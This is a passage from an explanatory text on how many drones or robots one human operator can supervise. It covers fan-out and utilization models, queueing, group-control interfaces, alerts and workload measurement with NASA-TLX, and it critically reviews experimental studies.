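The vehicle also waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count this wait (WTI) as part of interaction time (IT), so they write the denominator as IT(WTI) + WT.

If a drone in the example waits 10 seconds in the queue and another 15 because the operator has not noticed the problem, fan-out falls to 180/(20 + 25) + 1 = 5. This is half the original figure, although neither the drones nor the operator's speed at the task has changed.

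Cummings and Mitchell estimated such waits in an experiment in which 12 people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated armed aircraft on a mission against air defenses. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, at most levels of support, armed and fired the weapons. Three people worked with each of four levels of decision support:

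- Manual support listed targets and times in a table.
- Passive support showed the same information as a colored timeline for each aircraft.
- Active support also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- Superactive support used the timeline and armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

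Each participant completed an easier session with seven events that required a new plan and a harder one with 13. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35.0 seconds and waits from lost awareness 263.7 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. Even with superactive support, where the software did most of the work, the reduction was 36%.

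Active support performed worst, although the researchers had expected it to keep operators involved. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the experiment, attributes this to the highlighted bottlenecks, which led operators to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft. Fixing one conflict could create another, and meanwhile an aircraft might fly into a threat area. Superactive support gave the best results on several measures, but operators using it also allowed more attacks on friendly targets. Fan-out measures only time, so it can favor a design that makes operators fast even if they occasionally make disastrous mistakes with it.

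The experiment is good evidence that waiting matters, but weak evidence for any particular capacity. With three people at each level, one unusual participant could change the result. All participants supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test the predicted limits. The figure for lost awareness is inferred from software records of when an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, but an operator who is thinking may also look inactive.

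The formula underestimates how many drones one operator can handle because adding the wait to the denominator partly counts the same seconds twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Waits that nobody has noticed are not counted twice, since the operator isn't working on any drone during those seconds. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction, which is the right way to read the 5 in the example.

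### The 70% rule

Another way to allow for waiting is to cap the operator's utilization, the fraction of her time spent on tasks that demand a response. For N identical systems, utilization is N × IT/(NT + IT). Each drone in the example takes 20 seconds out of every 200, or 10% of the operator's time, so a cap of 70% allows seven drones.

In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the 70% figure back at least to a 1978 study by David Schmidt, who modeled air traffic control as a queue. In Schmidt's model, the average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that people who redirected simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70% utilization. In 2010 Cummings and colleagues found the same effect in operators who controlled several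 unmanned aircraft with the help of planning software.

Lee and colleagues call these findings robust. That seems too strong, since Schmidt's result concerns delays in a queue and the two later ones come from overlapping research teams. Queueing theory also doesn't predict a sudden jump in delays at 70% utilization. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and random service times, the average wait equals one average interaction time at 50% utilization, a little over two at 70%, four at 80% and nine at 90%. The wait grows more steeply as utilization rises, and 70% is a reasonable limit to choose.

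Lee and colleagues did not find a threshold in their own experiment either. Twenty-eight people set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working continuously after breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of each break, so it climbed from about 33% to 90% as the work went on. The error rate rose linearly, from about 28% of decisions to 36%. But high utilization always came late in a work period, so time without rest may explain part of the increase. The experiment also provides little evidence about an operator who is 70% busy for a whole shift.

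The rule is therefore a sensible default for a first estimate, but on its own it is weak support for a staffing decision. It leaves the operator 30% of her time to check the drones that have not sent a request, and whether that is enough depends on how much she has to check.

Low utilization can also mislead. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots difficult tasks, uses tests of a single robot to estimate how busy one operator would be with ten. Across four tasks, the operator would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, far below the cap. The fan-out formula, applied to the same measurements, would allow 33 robots per operator for the most demanding task and 118 for the least demanding. However, the paper warns that its averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

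Operators may lose less performance than expected by keeping some capacity in reserve. Whetten and colleagues had people search simulated buildings for bombs with six robots, either alone or in pairs. People working alone controlled an average of 3.47 robots, compared with 2.19 for each member of a pair, but the number of bombs found per person did not differ significantly. In a harder version with 14 robots, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, which suggests they had spare attention. However, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs, compared with 3.56 for each member of a pair. Only eight people worked alone, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

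### Simulating the queue

A queue simulation can show how long a drone waits when the operator is busy, which averages can't, and it needs little more than the two times already measured. The program draws a random flying time for each drone and moves its clock to the first request. If the operator is free, it draws a random interaction time and marks her as busy until that time has passed. If she is busy, the drone joins the queue. The program records each wait and repeats the process for thousands of simulated shifts.

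A standard queueing formula gives the results for the example directly. The table assumes that flying times and interaction times vary randomly around 180 and 20 seconds, with many short and a few long, and that the operator takes requests in order of arrival.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2 s | 4% |
| 5 | 48% | 10 s | 19% |
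| 7 | 64% | 19 s | 32% |
| 10 | 83% | 40 s | 57% |

With seven drones, the operator is busy 64% of the time, rather than the 70% the utilization formula gives, because a waiting drone can't make another request.

The last column matters if requests have a deadline. The power-line pilot described earlier had 40 seconds to judge a detour. An operator who needs 20 seconds for the judgment has to start within 20 seconds of the request, and with five drones she would start too late on about one request in five. Keeping late starts below 5% would limit her to two drones. Few jobs consist entirely of such urgent requests, and she could take the urgent ones first. Still, the same times of 180 and 20 seconds can lead to an answer of 10, 7, 5 or 2 drones, depending on how much waiting the planner accepts. The task analysis should determine the acceptable wait, since it gives the time allowed for each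 task.

The table leaves out waits caused by loss of situation awareness, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be the largest part of the waiting time. A simulation can include these waits by adding a random delay before the operator notices each request, but someone has to measure that delay first.

### Predicting overload from moment to moment

All these methods give one number for a whole shift, but an operator with five drones may be idle one moment and overloaded five minutes later. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) turns fan-out into a model that predicts in real time whether the operator will fail to deal with a particular problem.

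Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how it works. The operator supervises five simulated aircraft among 18 hazard areas, one of which jumps to a new position every four seconds. When an aircraft's path crosses a hazard, the model uses three measurements that correspond to terms in the fan-out formula:

- The time between the moment the path first crosses the hazard and the predicted moment of contact stands in for neglect time.
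- The time the operator has spent looking at the aircraft, its target or the hazard, according to an eye tracker, stands in for the wait caused by poor allocation of attention.
- The number of times her gaze has settled on unrelated objects stands in for the wait in the queue.

Every half second the model calculates the probability that the aircraft will suffer damage. If the probability is high enough, the hazard flashes. Breslow and colleagues report that the model worked well on variants of the original task and that its warnings halved the rate of damage compared with no warnings.

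This result shows that the warnings were useful, but not that the predictions were accurate, since a system that flashed at every hazard might also halve the damage. Judging accuracy would require knowing what share of failures the model predicted and what share of its warnings were unnecessary.

Gartenberg and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, with 22 students, some saw the correct hazard flash and others saw a random one flash at the times chosen by the model. Damage averaged 1.86 instances per session with correct warnings and 3.95 with random ones. The other test, with 45 students, compared the model with a simple alert that flashed as soon as a path crossed a hazard. Damage averaged 3.77 instances with the model and 2.70 with the simple alert, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simple alert came about 41 seconds before possible contact, and the model's warning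 came about 27 seconds before. Students with the simple alert more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and came back too late. Students with the model's warning seemed more likely not to look at all.

With five aircraft, the eye tracker and the model were not measurably better than a plain alarm. A selective warning might do better in a larger fleet, where immediate alerts could come too often to be useful, but this would have to be tested separately.

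Chandarana and colleagues at NASA tried to predict the workload that operators feel, using data from ten of the pilots in their experiment with 12 delivery drones. After each trial the pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, and the researchers split the ratings on each scale into high and low at the median. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to predict whether a rating was high or low from measurements such as the number of new routes a pilot sent. The classifier was right for 76.3% of the ratings for effort, 74.7% for mental demand, 65.6% for time pressure and 64.3% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing.

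The time until a pilot first sent a new route was useful for all four scales, which Chandarana and colleagues interpret as a sign that switching attention to a different drone takes effort. But the accuracies are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried every combination of seven measurements and reported the best. Because of the pandemic, the pilots also worked in an unusual way, speaking their commands to a researcher who operated the controls. And "high" meant only above the median for this group, so the model can't be used to determine whether 12 drones were too many.

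### When the assumptions fail

The simple formula assumes that requests are independent, the systems are identical, switching between them takes no time, and all interactions are equally long. None of these assumptions holds in real operations, and the true capacity is usually lower than the calculated one as a result.

Requests that arrive together are the most serious problem. If a closure affects four of the drones at once, the operator deals with them one after another, and the last waits at least 60 seconds, however low her average utilization is. Nickerson and Skiena give the example of three cars that drive themselves except in traffic circles, where each needs an operator's full attention. If the operator can control the gaps between the cars, she can try to arrange them so that no two are in a circle at the same time. If other traffic can shorten the gaps, she has to send the cars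 through the city one at a time, and her fan-out is 1. The problem becomes much easier if a car can pull over and wait for her. A system's ability to wait safely may matter more than its average neglect time, but the formula does not include it.

Dependence can also raise capacity. Crandall and colleagues measured robots with 13 people and used the results to predict how quickly another 24 people would complete a search with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple surroundings, but in complex ones, people whose robots needed frequent instructions finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing nearby. A robotaxi operator can't do this, because each car has its own passenger.

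In a mixed fleet, averages hide the demanding systems. Suppose one of nine drones flies between tall buildings and has a neglect time of only 60 seconds. The fleet's average neglect time is still 167 seconds, so the formula allows nine drones, but they would take up 105% of the operator's time. Crandall and colleagues use a stricter test for mixed teams, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for an interaction with every other robot. This would limit the operator to the demanding drone and three others. The test can be too strict, because an operator who returned to the demanding drone after every three others could look after six others, though with no time to spare. The assumption of identical systems has persisted and, according to the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), is also built into Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs an operator's attention to the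 robots with the highest risk or uncertainty.

A capacity estimate is too high if it leaves out the time an operator needs to switch between robots. In Crandall and colleagues' experiments, a robot's performance took some time to recover after the operator returned to it, because she first had to work out what it was doing. If this adds 10 seconds to the 20 seconds of interaction, the simple formula gives 7 drones instead of 10, and the version with waiting time gives 4 instead of 5. The secondary-task method already includes at least part of the switching time, since people come to the robot from other work, so adding it again would make the estimate too low. Nobody has a good separate figure for switching time. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements when an operator turned to an aircraft, but not when she had understood its situation.

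Finally, interaction times vary, and variation lengthens the queue even if the average stays the same. Nine approvals of 10 seconds and one emergency of 110 seconds also average 20 seconds. But if the operator has seven drones and the other six are flying normally when the emergency begins, an average of nearly three will need her before it ends.

Crandall and colleagues note that a robot left alone for longer may also need a longer interaction. Better software can also lengthen the average interaction if it removes the easy requests and leaves the hard ones. If an update doubles the drones' neglect time to 360 seconds, but the remaining problems take 40 seconds each, the operator's fan-out is still 10.

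## Choosing how the operator commands many systems

Fan-out calculations assume that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. If a single command can direct a whole group, she may be able to supervise far more vehicles, but she will know less about each one.

Suppose an operator has to search a bay with 20 drones. If she enters six waypoints for each drone, she makes 120 entries. She could instead draw four search areas and let software divide the drones among them, and she would still draw only four areas with 40 drones. She could also start a search pattern that someone prepared before the mission. Or the drones could choose their own routes and alert her only when something goes wrong. If each drone then needs a minute of help twice an hour, 20 drones take up 40 minutes of every hour, and 30 drones take up all of it.

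| Form of control | How effort grows | What the operator stops seeing | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command each vehicle | With every vehicle added | The rest of the fleet, while she works on one vehicle | Several vehicles need commands at once |
| Assign an area or goal to a group | With the number of areas, and only slightly with the number of vehicles | Which vehicle is doing what | Each vehicle matters individually, or the software divides the work badly |
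| Call a pre-planned group behavior | Mostly before the mission, then with the number of calls and failures | The state of individual vehicles | Events depart from the plan, or she has to pick vehicles by hand |
| Respond only to exceptions | With the number of faults, which usually rises with the fleet | Anything that triggers no alert | A fault triggers no alert, or many alerts arrive together |

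### Commanding vehicles one at a time

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 16 people each worked with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a building whose layout they did not know at first. The operator selected one robot at a time, gave it a destination and corrected its route if necessary. When the robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image. Operators earned a point for each object collected and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end.

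The average score was highest with four to six robots. With eight, participants collected no more objects than with six, and they lost more robots. They could have left two of the eight outside, but only three participants used fewer robots than they had. On average, participants sent more than six into the building in the first minute, and many then spent the last minute ordering out robots that hadn't collected anything. A company that gives an operator eight vehicles therefore can't rely on her to notice that she would do better with six.

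### Giving a group an area to search

*To Swarm or Not to Swarm* (Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, 2026) compares individual and group control of 20 drones in a simulated search at sea. Each participant used three interfaces: one for setting a route for each drone, one for assigning task areas to the swarm with adjustable templates, and one that combined both.

Task areas gave the best results overall. With them, participants reported substantially lower workload and better situation awareness than when they set separate routes. They also found more objects, covered more of the sea, kept more of the drones in use and entered far fewer commands. The awareness result is the least certain, because participants rated their own awareness, and a person who has lost track of a drone may not realize it. The search results are firmer evidence because they come from the simulator's logs.

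The combined interface also reduced workload compared with separate routes, but participants did worse at detecting objects than with task areas alone. Bjurling and colleagues report that the combined interface added "meta-control" demands, meaning the work of managing the control modes. An option to control single drones can therefore impair performance even if it is meant only for occasional use. A designer who needs that option for emergencies should make switching easy and test whether the extra choice slows people down.

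A search at sea suits group control because any drone can search any patch of water. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulation, in which 31 people used a tablet to guide 20 robots to a target. The robots could not detect hazards such as a spreading fire, so participants marked dangerous squares on the map, which all the robots then avoided. Participants could also swipe across the screen to push nearby robots in one direction. They brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of the tasks, but more than half of the robots reached it in only about 67%. One robot at the target may be enough for a search, but a delivery company needs nearly all of its robots to arrive. The study did not compare this interface with any other, so individual commands might have worked better or worse.

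Marking a hazard can save work even if the vehicles are not interchangeable. A robotaxi operator could mark a flooded street once for all her cars, instead of advising each one as it arrives.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a US military field exercise in November 2021, in which small drones and ground robots searched a training town for targets. Two people, who had both helped develop the system, mostly took turns commanding the swarm. On the main days, it had 81 to 93 real vehicles and, on most shifts, at least 30 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way.

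The team did most of the planning before the mission, writing a multiphase plan. The commander, wearing a virtual reality headset, started each phase when conditions were right and could also order additional "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. For each tactic, the commander could name particular vehicles, name a group or let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages by themselves. The commander still relied on a crew to change the batteries, watch for safety in the field and run the communications software.

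Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. The scale ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. The algorithm's neural networks were trained on a different job, supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average value from a model for visual workload. This is a serious gap because the work was largely visual and a fixed average cannot rise when the display becomes crowded. On the other hand, stress also raises heart rate, so some estimates were probably too high.

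Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) passed the overload threshold, and these came from eight of the 12 shifts. Overload was much more common in some periods. On November 16, when visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, 16.2% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload.

The number of vehicles did not predict these peaks well. The longest unbroken overload, on November 17, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue tactics to about 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

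Workload rose when group control broke down and the commander had to think about individual vehicles. One commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software's choice of vehicles. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the software assigned both kinds. The commander once had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the crew in the field. The highest single workload estimate of the exercise came while the other commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been disabled.

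These results are compatible with limits of about five to seven vehicles for an operator who watches each one individually. The opening plan on November 16 contained eight tactics, so the commander could begin by following eight group tasks instead of 91 vehicles. If each vehicle had needed 20 seconds of attention, checking all 91 once would have taken half an hour, longer than the drones' batteries lasted. The mission also tolerated losses, since a disabled drone flew back to the launch area while the others carried on. A robotaxi company can't accept the loss of a vehicle carrying passengers. Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue but not situation awareness, so their results do not support giving one person 100 vehicles that each need individual care.

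### Group summaries and individual views

Group commands reduce what the operator has to enter, but not necessarily what she has to read. Soorati, Zauner and colleagues (2024) point out that swarms without central control scale well but can overload operators with data, and they propose a hybrid that adds some hierarchy. A display can also help by summarizing the group's state and showing single vehicles only when the operator needs them.

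The FleetScape study suggests that people lose something when they rely on the overview. Its main display is a "sandtable", a three-dimensional miniature of the site that the pilot sees through a mixed reality headset. A flat map and a status board for alerts are beside it. Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each. Xu and colleagues paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked about the progress of the mission and the state of the drones.

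| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of individual drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of the mission fell only slightly as the fleet grew, but awareness of individual drones fell sharply, with nearly all of that drop between 5 and 10 drones. The figures therefore support Xu and colleagues' range of 5 to 10 drones better for mission awareness than for awareness of individual drones. One licensed pilot called 5 drones comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

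The lower output per drone with 15 drones is harder to interpret, because some drones may have run out of nearby points to inspect. Together, the 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points, compared with about 380 for ten drones.

Two pilots asked for control groups, for example one for all the drones at the same building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. Early versions automatically centered, rotated and zoomed the sandtable whenever a pilot selected a drone. This was quick, but pilots said that it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler movement. The study didn't compare the sandtable with another display, so it can't show whether the sandtable works better than an ordinary screen.

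### Alerts and the loss of overview

With five drones, the FleetScape pilots had time to improve the routes, but with larger fleets they mostly reacted to alerts. How well an operator can work by reacting to alerts depends on what information the alerts contain and where they appear.

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested how alerts affect people new to the job. Participants, mostly students, watched either three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. In half the sessions, a list beside the map also showed a warning when a robot strayed. One robot began to stray every five seconds. If the participant did not redirect it, it either returned to its path after six seconds or stopped. The analysis covered 21 people, who each spent two and a half minutes on each of the four combinations of three or six robots, with or without warnings.

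With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of stoppages from two to zero, and participants redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, participants redirected them about one second sooner, but warnings made no significant difference to the number of stoppages. Even with six robots, warnings added only about 170 points to the average score, out of a possible 9,000, because the robots were on their paths most of the time.

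The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Bahodi and colleagues report that this made participants lose their overview of the other robots, but the finding comes from interviews, and the study did not test what participants knew. Watching the list was sensible here because every straying robot triggered a warning, but it would be dangerous with an alarm system that misses some faults. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which might keep the operator's eyes on the whole scene but still needs testing.

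The experiment probably understates how hard it would be to supervise six robots in practice. In a real fleet, twice as many robots would usually mean about twice as many faults. Here, the robots strayed at the same overall rate in both team sizes, so each robot in the larger team failed half as often. Participants had more places to watch but no more faults to deal with. They also rated the robots in the larger team as more capable, perhaps partly because some robots corrected themselves before the participant could react. If so, participants trusted the robots more partly because they were slower to step in.

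### Guidance on where to look next

When several vehicles need help, the operator can't tell from separate alerts which one to help first, but software could work this out. Crandall and colleagues modeled their eight-robot team using data from their first experiment, then used the model to find the best order of priorities for each minute of the mission. In the later minutes, for example, sending more robots into the building had low priority. The model predicted that people who followed these priorities would score nearly three points more.

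Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the interface. In the first they chose the next robot without advice, in the second the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in the third they clicked a "Next" button and the software chose for them. Scores did not differ significantly between versions, though the average was lowest when the software chose. People also spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in that version than when they chose for themselves, partly because they first had to find out what was happening to a robot they had not selected.

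Automatic selection reduced participants' reported workload, but many found it frustrating. Eight of the 12 liked it least, and eight preferred the highlighted recommendations. However, participants' choices matched the model's only about 60% of the time when they saw recommendations, compared with about 50% when they did not. Several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed.

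A minor equipment change made the model's predictions inaccurate. Between the two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search time from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to put the new times into the model before they could judge its other predictions. A software update or a less experienced operator could have a similar effect in a working fleet.

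Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. The scores alone do not establish this, because 12 people are too few to reveal a moderate difference between the versions. The longer interactions and the model's sensitivity to small changes are better reasons to let operators overrule it.

### When explanations help

The interface recommended robots by highlighting them but gave no reasons, and three-quarters of the participants did not consider its recommendations ideal or important. One participant ignored them because they were confusing. Even the researchers could not explain why the model gave high priority to correcting routes in the first minute. Brief reasons might have helped people decide which recommendations to follow.

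None of these experiments compared displays with and without explanations, but they offer indirect evidence that an explanation is most useful when it answers a question the operator would otherwise have to investigate. In the experiment by Bahodi and colleagues, 17 of the 21 participants tried to redirect straying robots themselves instead of waiting, partly because they could not tell whether a robot would recover. One participant suggested displaying the chance of recovery. If that figure were reliable, an operator could leave alone a robot with a 90% chance and help one with a 20% chance. The swarm commander who had to work out why vehicles were returning might have benefited from running totals of the vehicles that had finished and those that were disabled.

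Showing a vehicle's planned actions can also help the operator anticipate problems. FleetScape pilots said that the planned routes and inspection points helped them understand where the drones were going. The display also showed the points that the drones had already scanned, but one pilot switched these off to reduce clutter, and another confused them with the inspection points and became unsure what the drones were doing.

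Written explanations take time to read and draw the operator's eyes away from the map. The power-line pilot had only 15 seconds to spare when she judged a detour. At four words a second, reading a 60-word explanation would take all 15 unless it saved her a check. An urgent alert should therefore give its reason in a few words, such as "high terrain on new route", and let her open the details if she wants them. Explanations of routine behavior, or of problems she can do nothing about, only add reading. A convincing explanation of a wrong proposal could make her less likely to check it, so explanations should direct her to evidence she can verify, such as the height of the terrain along the route.

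## Measuring workload in trials

A trial can show where overload begins only if it overloads some of the people who take part. Suppose a company expects one operator to supervise six inspection drones. If it tests her with six and all goes well, it still doesn't know how close she was to her limit. It should also test her with two, four, eight and ten. Requests for help should increase with the number of drones, as they would in service.

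### Designing the trial

As in measurements of neglect time, the participants should have the same skills as the people who will do the job. They should practice until they stop improving, because beginners' mistakes can look like overload. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, gave airline pilots a simulated flight with four levels of difficulty. During practice, a pilot had to get at least 60% of responses right before moving up a level. A company testing a real job would need a higher pass mark.

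The order of the load levels matters because operators improve with practice and tire over time. Morgan and Hancock (2011), in *The Effect of Prior Task Loading on Mental Workload*, also describe hysteresis in driving, where workload depends partly on how demanding the preceding period was. Six drones may therefore feel harder to supervise after a session with ten than after a session with two. Different operators should go through the levels in different orders, with breaks between levels.

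Many trials are too short and too eventful to show how people cope with quiet periods. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated ship's engine room in 9.5-minute runs. Each run contained two faults of two minutes each, so something was wrong about 42% of the time. This design was reasonable for comparing two displays, which was the study's purpose, but it can't show whether an engineer would notice a fault after three uneventful hours.

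Testing every load level for a full shift would take each drone operator five days. A quicker plan is to find the approximate limit in sessions of about an hour, then run full shifts at the proposed fleet size. The full shifts should have realistic quiet periods and one serious failure that the operator does not expect, late in the shift for at least some operators. Only the first such failure is a surprise, so 20 operators provide 20 useful observations. Even if all 20 cope, the true proportion of operators who would fail to cope could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

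Hamann and colleagues excluded two of their 16 pilots for sleepiness, which made it easier to isolate the effect of task difficulty. A staffing trial should keep sleepy participants, because some operators will come to work tired.

### Why errors appear late

Researchers can look for overload by measuring the operator's performance on the main task, such as how quickly she answers requests and how often she makes mistakes. These measures matter most for safety, but they may change only after she has no spare capacity left.

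Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, explain this with a hypothetical curve for two pilots. At first both can meet rising demand with more effort and perform equally well, even if one has much less spare capacity. As demand grows further, their performance begins to fall, and the pilot with less spare capacity does worse. A company that looks only at errors would not notice the difference until one of them was already struggling.

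Operators can also maintain visible results by neglecting other work. Hart and Staveland note in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* that people may respond to high demand by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. A drone operator might keep answering alerts on time but stop checking the drones that have sent none. The trial should therefore record those checks as well as responses to alerts.

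Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, observed a similar pattern among 34 people with the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires for this work. Participants answered requests from simulated automated shuttles, first with no other task and then while doing a memory task. In the memory task, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that.

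| Average result | No memory task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve it | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |

Workload ratings rose substantially, but the time to accept a request did not change significantly. Accepting a request took only a click, so it was a poor test of whether people could still think clearly. Resolving a request took significantly longer with the harder version of the memory task than with the easier one, but not significantly longer than with no memory task. However, everyone did the condition without the memory task first, so practice may have hidden a slowdown.

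The trial should also report how many answers missed the deadline from the task analysis, because an average response time can hide them.

### Using a second task to measure spare capacity

A second task may show how much spare capacity an operator has when the main task does not. For example, a tone could sound at random intervals, and the operator would press a button in response whenever she had attention to spare. If she responds in one second with two drones, in three seconds with six and hardly at all with eight, her spare capacity is shrinking, even if she still handles every drone correctly.

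Response times on a second task may change with spare capacity while performance on the main task remains stable, according to *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019). Time also has a true zero, so four seconds is twice as long as two, whereas a workload rating of 80 does not necessarily mean twice the workload of 40.

To measure workload, the second task must stay the same while the main load changes. Schrank and colleagues used theirs to add load instead. Correct answers on the memory task fell from 29.7 to 28.3 out of 30, but the version with the lower score was also harder. The researchers also told participants that neglecting the task would disable the vehicle, which made it a second duty instead of something to do with spare attention.

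A second task can mislead in other ways. Some operators will put it ahead of supervising the drones, so the instructions must make clear which comes first. A task that uses a tone may not detect visual overload, which a signal on the screen would test better. Any artificial task also adds to the workload it is supposed to measure. One solution is to use real low-priority work, such as routine messages, and record how long the messages wait.

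### Ratings during the work

An operator can also report her workload as a single number every few minutes. This can reveal a brief peak that she might forget by the end of the session. Hamann and colleagues had participants say their rating aloud after each block of about five minutes, which avoided interrupting the task.

Harris and colleagues point out that a one-number rating disturbs the work less than a long questionnaire but reveals little about the cause of the workload. An operator who rates her workload as high might be short of time, confused by the display or frustrated with the software. The prompt for a rating also interrupts her, and she may ignore it when she is busiest. The trial should record missing ratings, because leaving them out would make the busiest periods look easier than they were.

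### Calculating a NASA-TLX score

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) takes longer to complete but shows more about the source of the workload. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, she also chooses which aspect contributed more to her workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times she chooses an aspect is its weight, from 0 to 5.

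These are invented ratings from an operator who has just supervised eight drones:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **335** | **15** | **1,080** |

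The weighted score is 1,080/15 = 72.0. The unweighted or "raw" score is the average of the six ratings, 335/6 = 55.8. Most of the difference comes from physical demand, which has a weight of one sixth in the raw score and zero in the weighted one. A study that reports "a TLX score of 56" without naming the version is therefore hard to compare with others.

People often make mistakes on the performance scale because a low number means good performance. If this operator had read it the other way round, she would have entered 60 instead of 40, and her weighted score would have been 74.7. Hart and Staveland consider spoken ratings the least desirable method partly because of this confusion.

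Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and the raw score was more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive depending on the study. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases. *Weight watchers* points out that the original weighting method does not let people directly express that two aspects matter equally. The effect would be small here, since the score would have been 72.3 if the operator had placed time pressure just above mental demand.

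A deeper objection to both versions is that averaging assumes that the step from 20 to 40 represents the same increase as the step from 60 to 80, and that a point of frustration can be traded for a point of effort. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* challenges both versions on such grounds. Hart and Staveland concede that the ratings may not have equal intervals. Still, they found that repeating the ratings four weeks later gave similar results (a correlation of 0.83), and Hart's review of 550 studies describes the index as reliably sensitive to changes in the task.

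For a staffing trial, the weighted score is the better main result. The weights take about two minutes to collect for each type of task, and they prevent an irrelevant scale from lowering the score of a desk job. The company should also report the raw score, which needs no further data, for comparison with studies that used only the raw score. It should report the six separate ratings at each load level too, because high time pressure and high frustration call for different remedies.

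### Why no universal score marks overload

Workload research has no general red line, and NASA-TLX does not provide one. Hart wrote in 2006 that a useful red line was still a long way off, and the reasons she and Staveland gave still apply.

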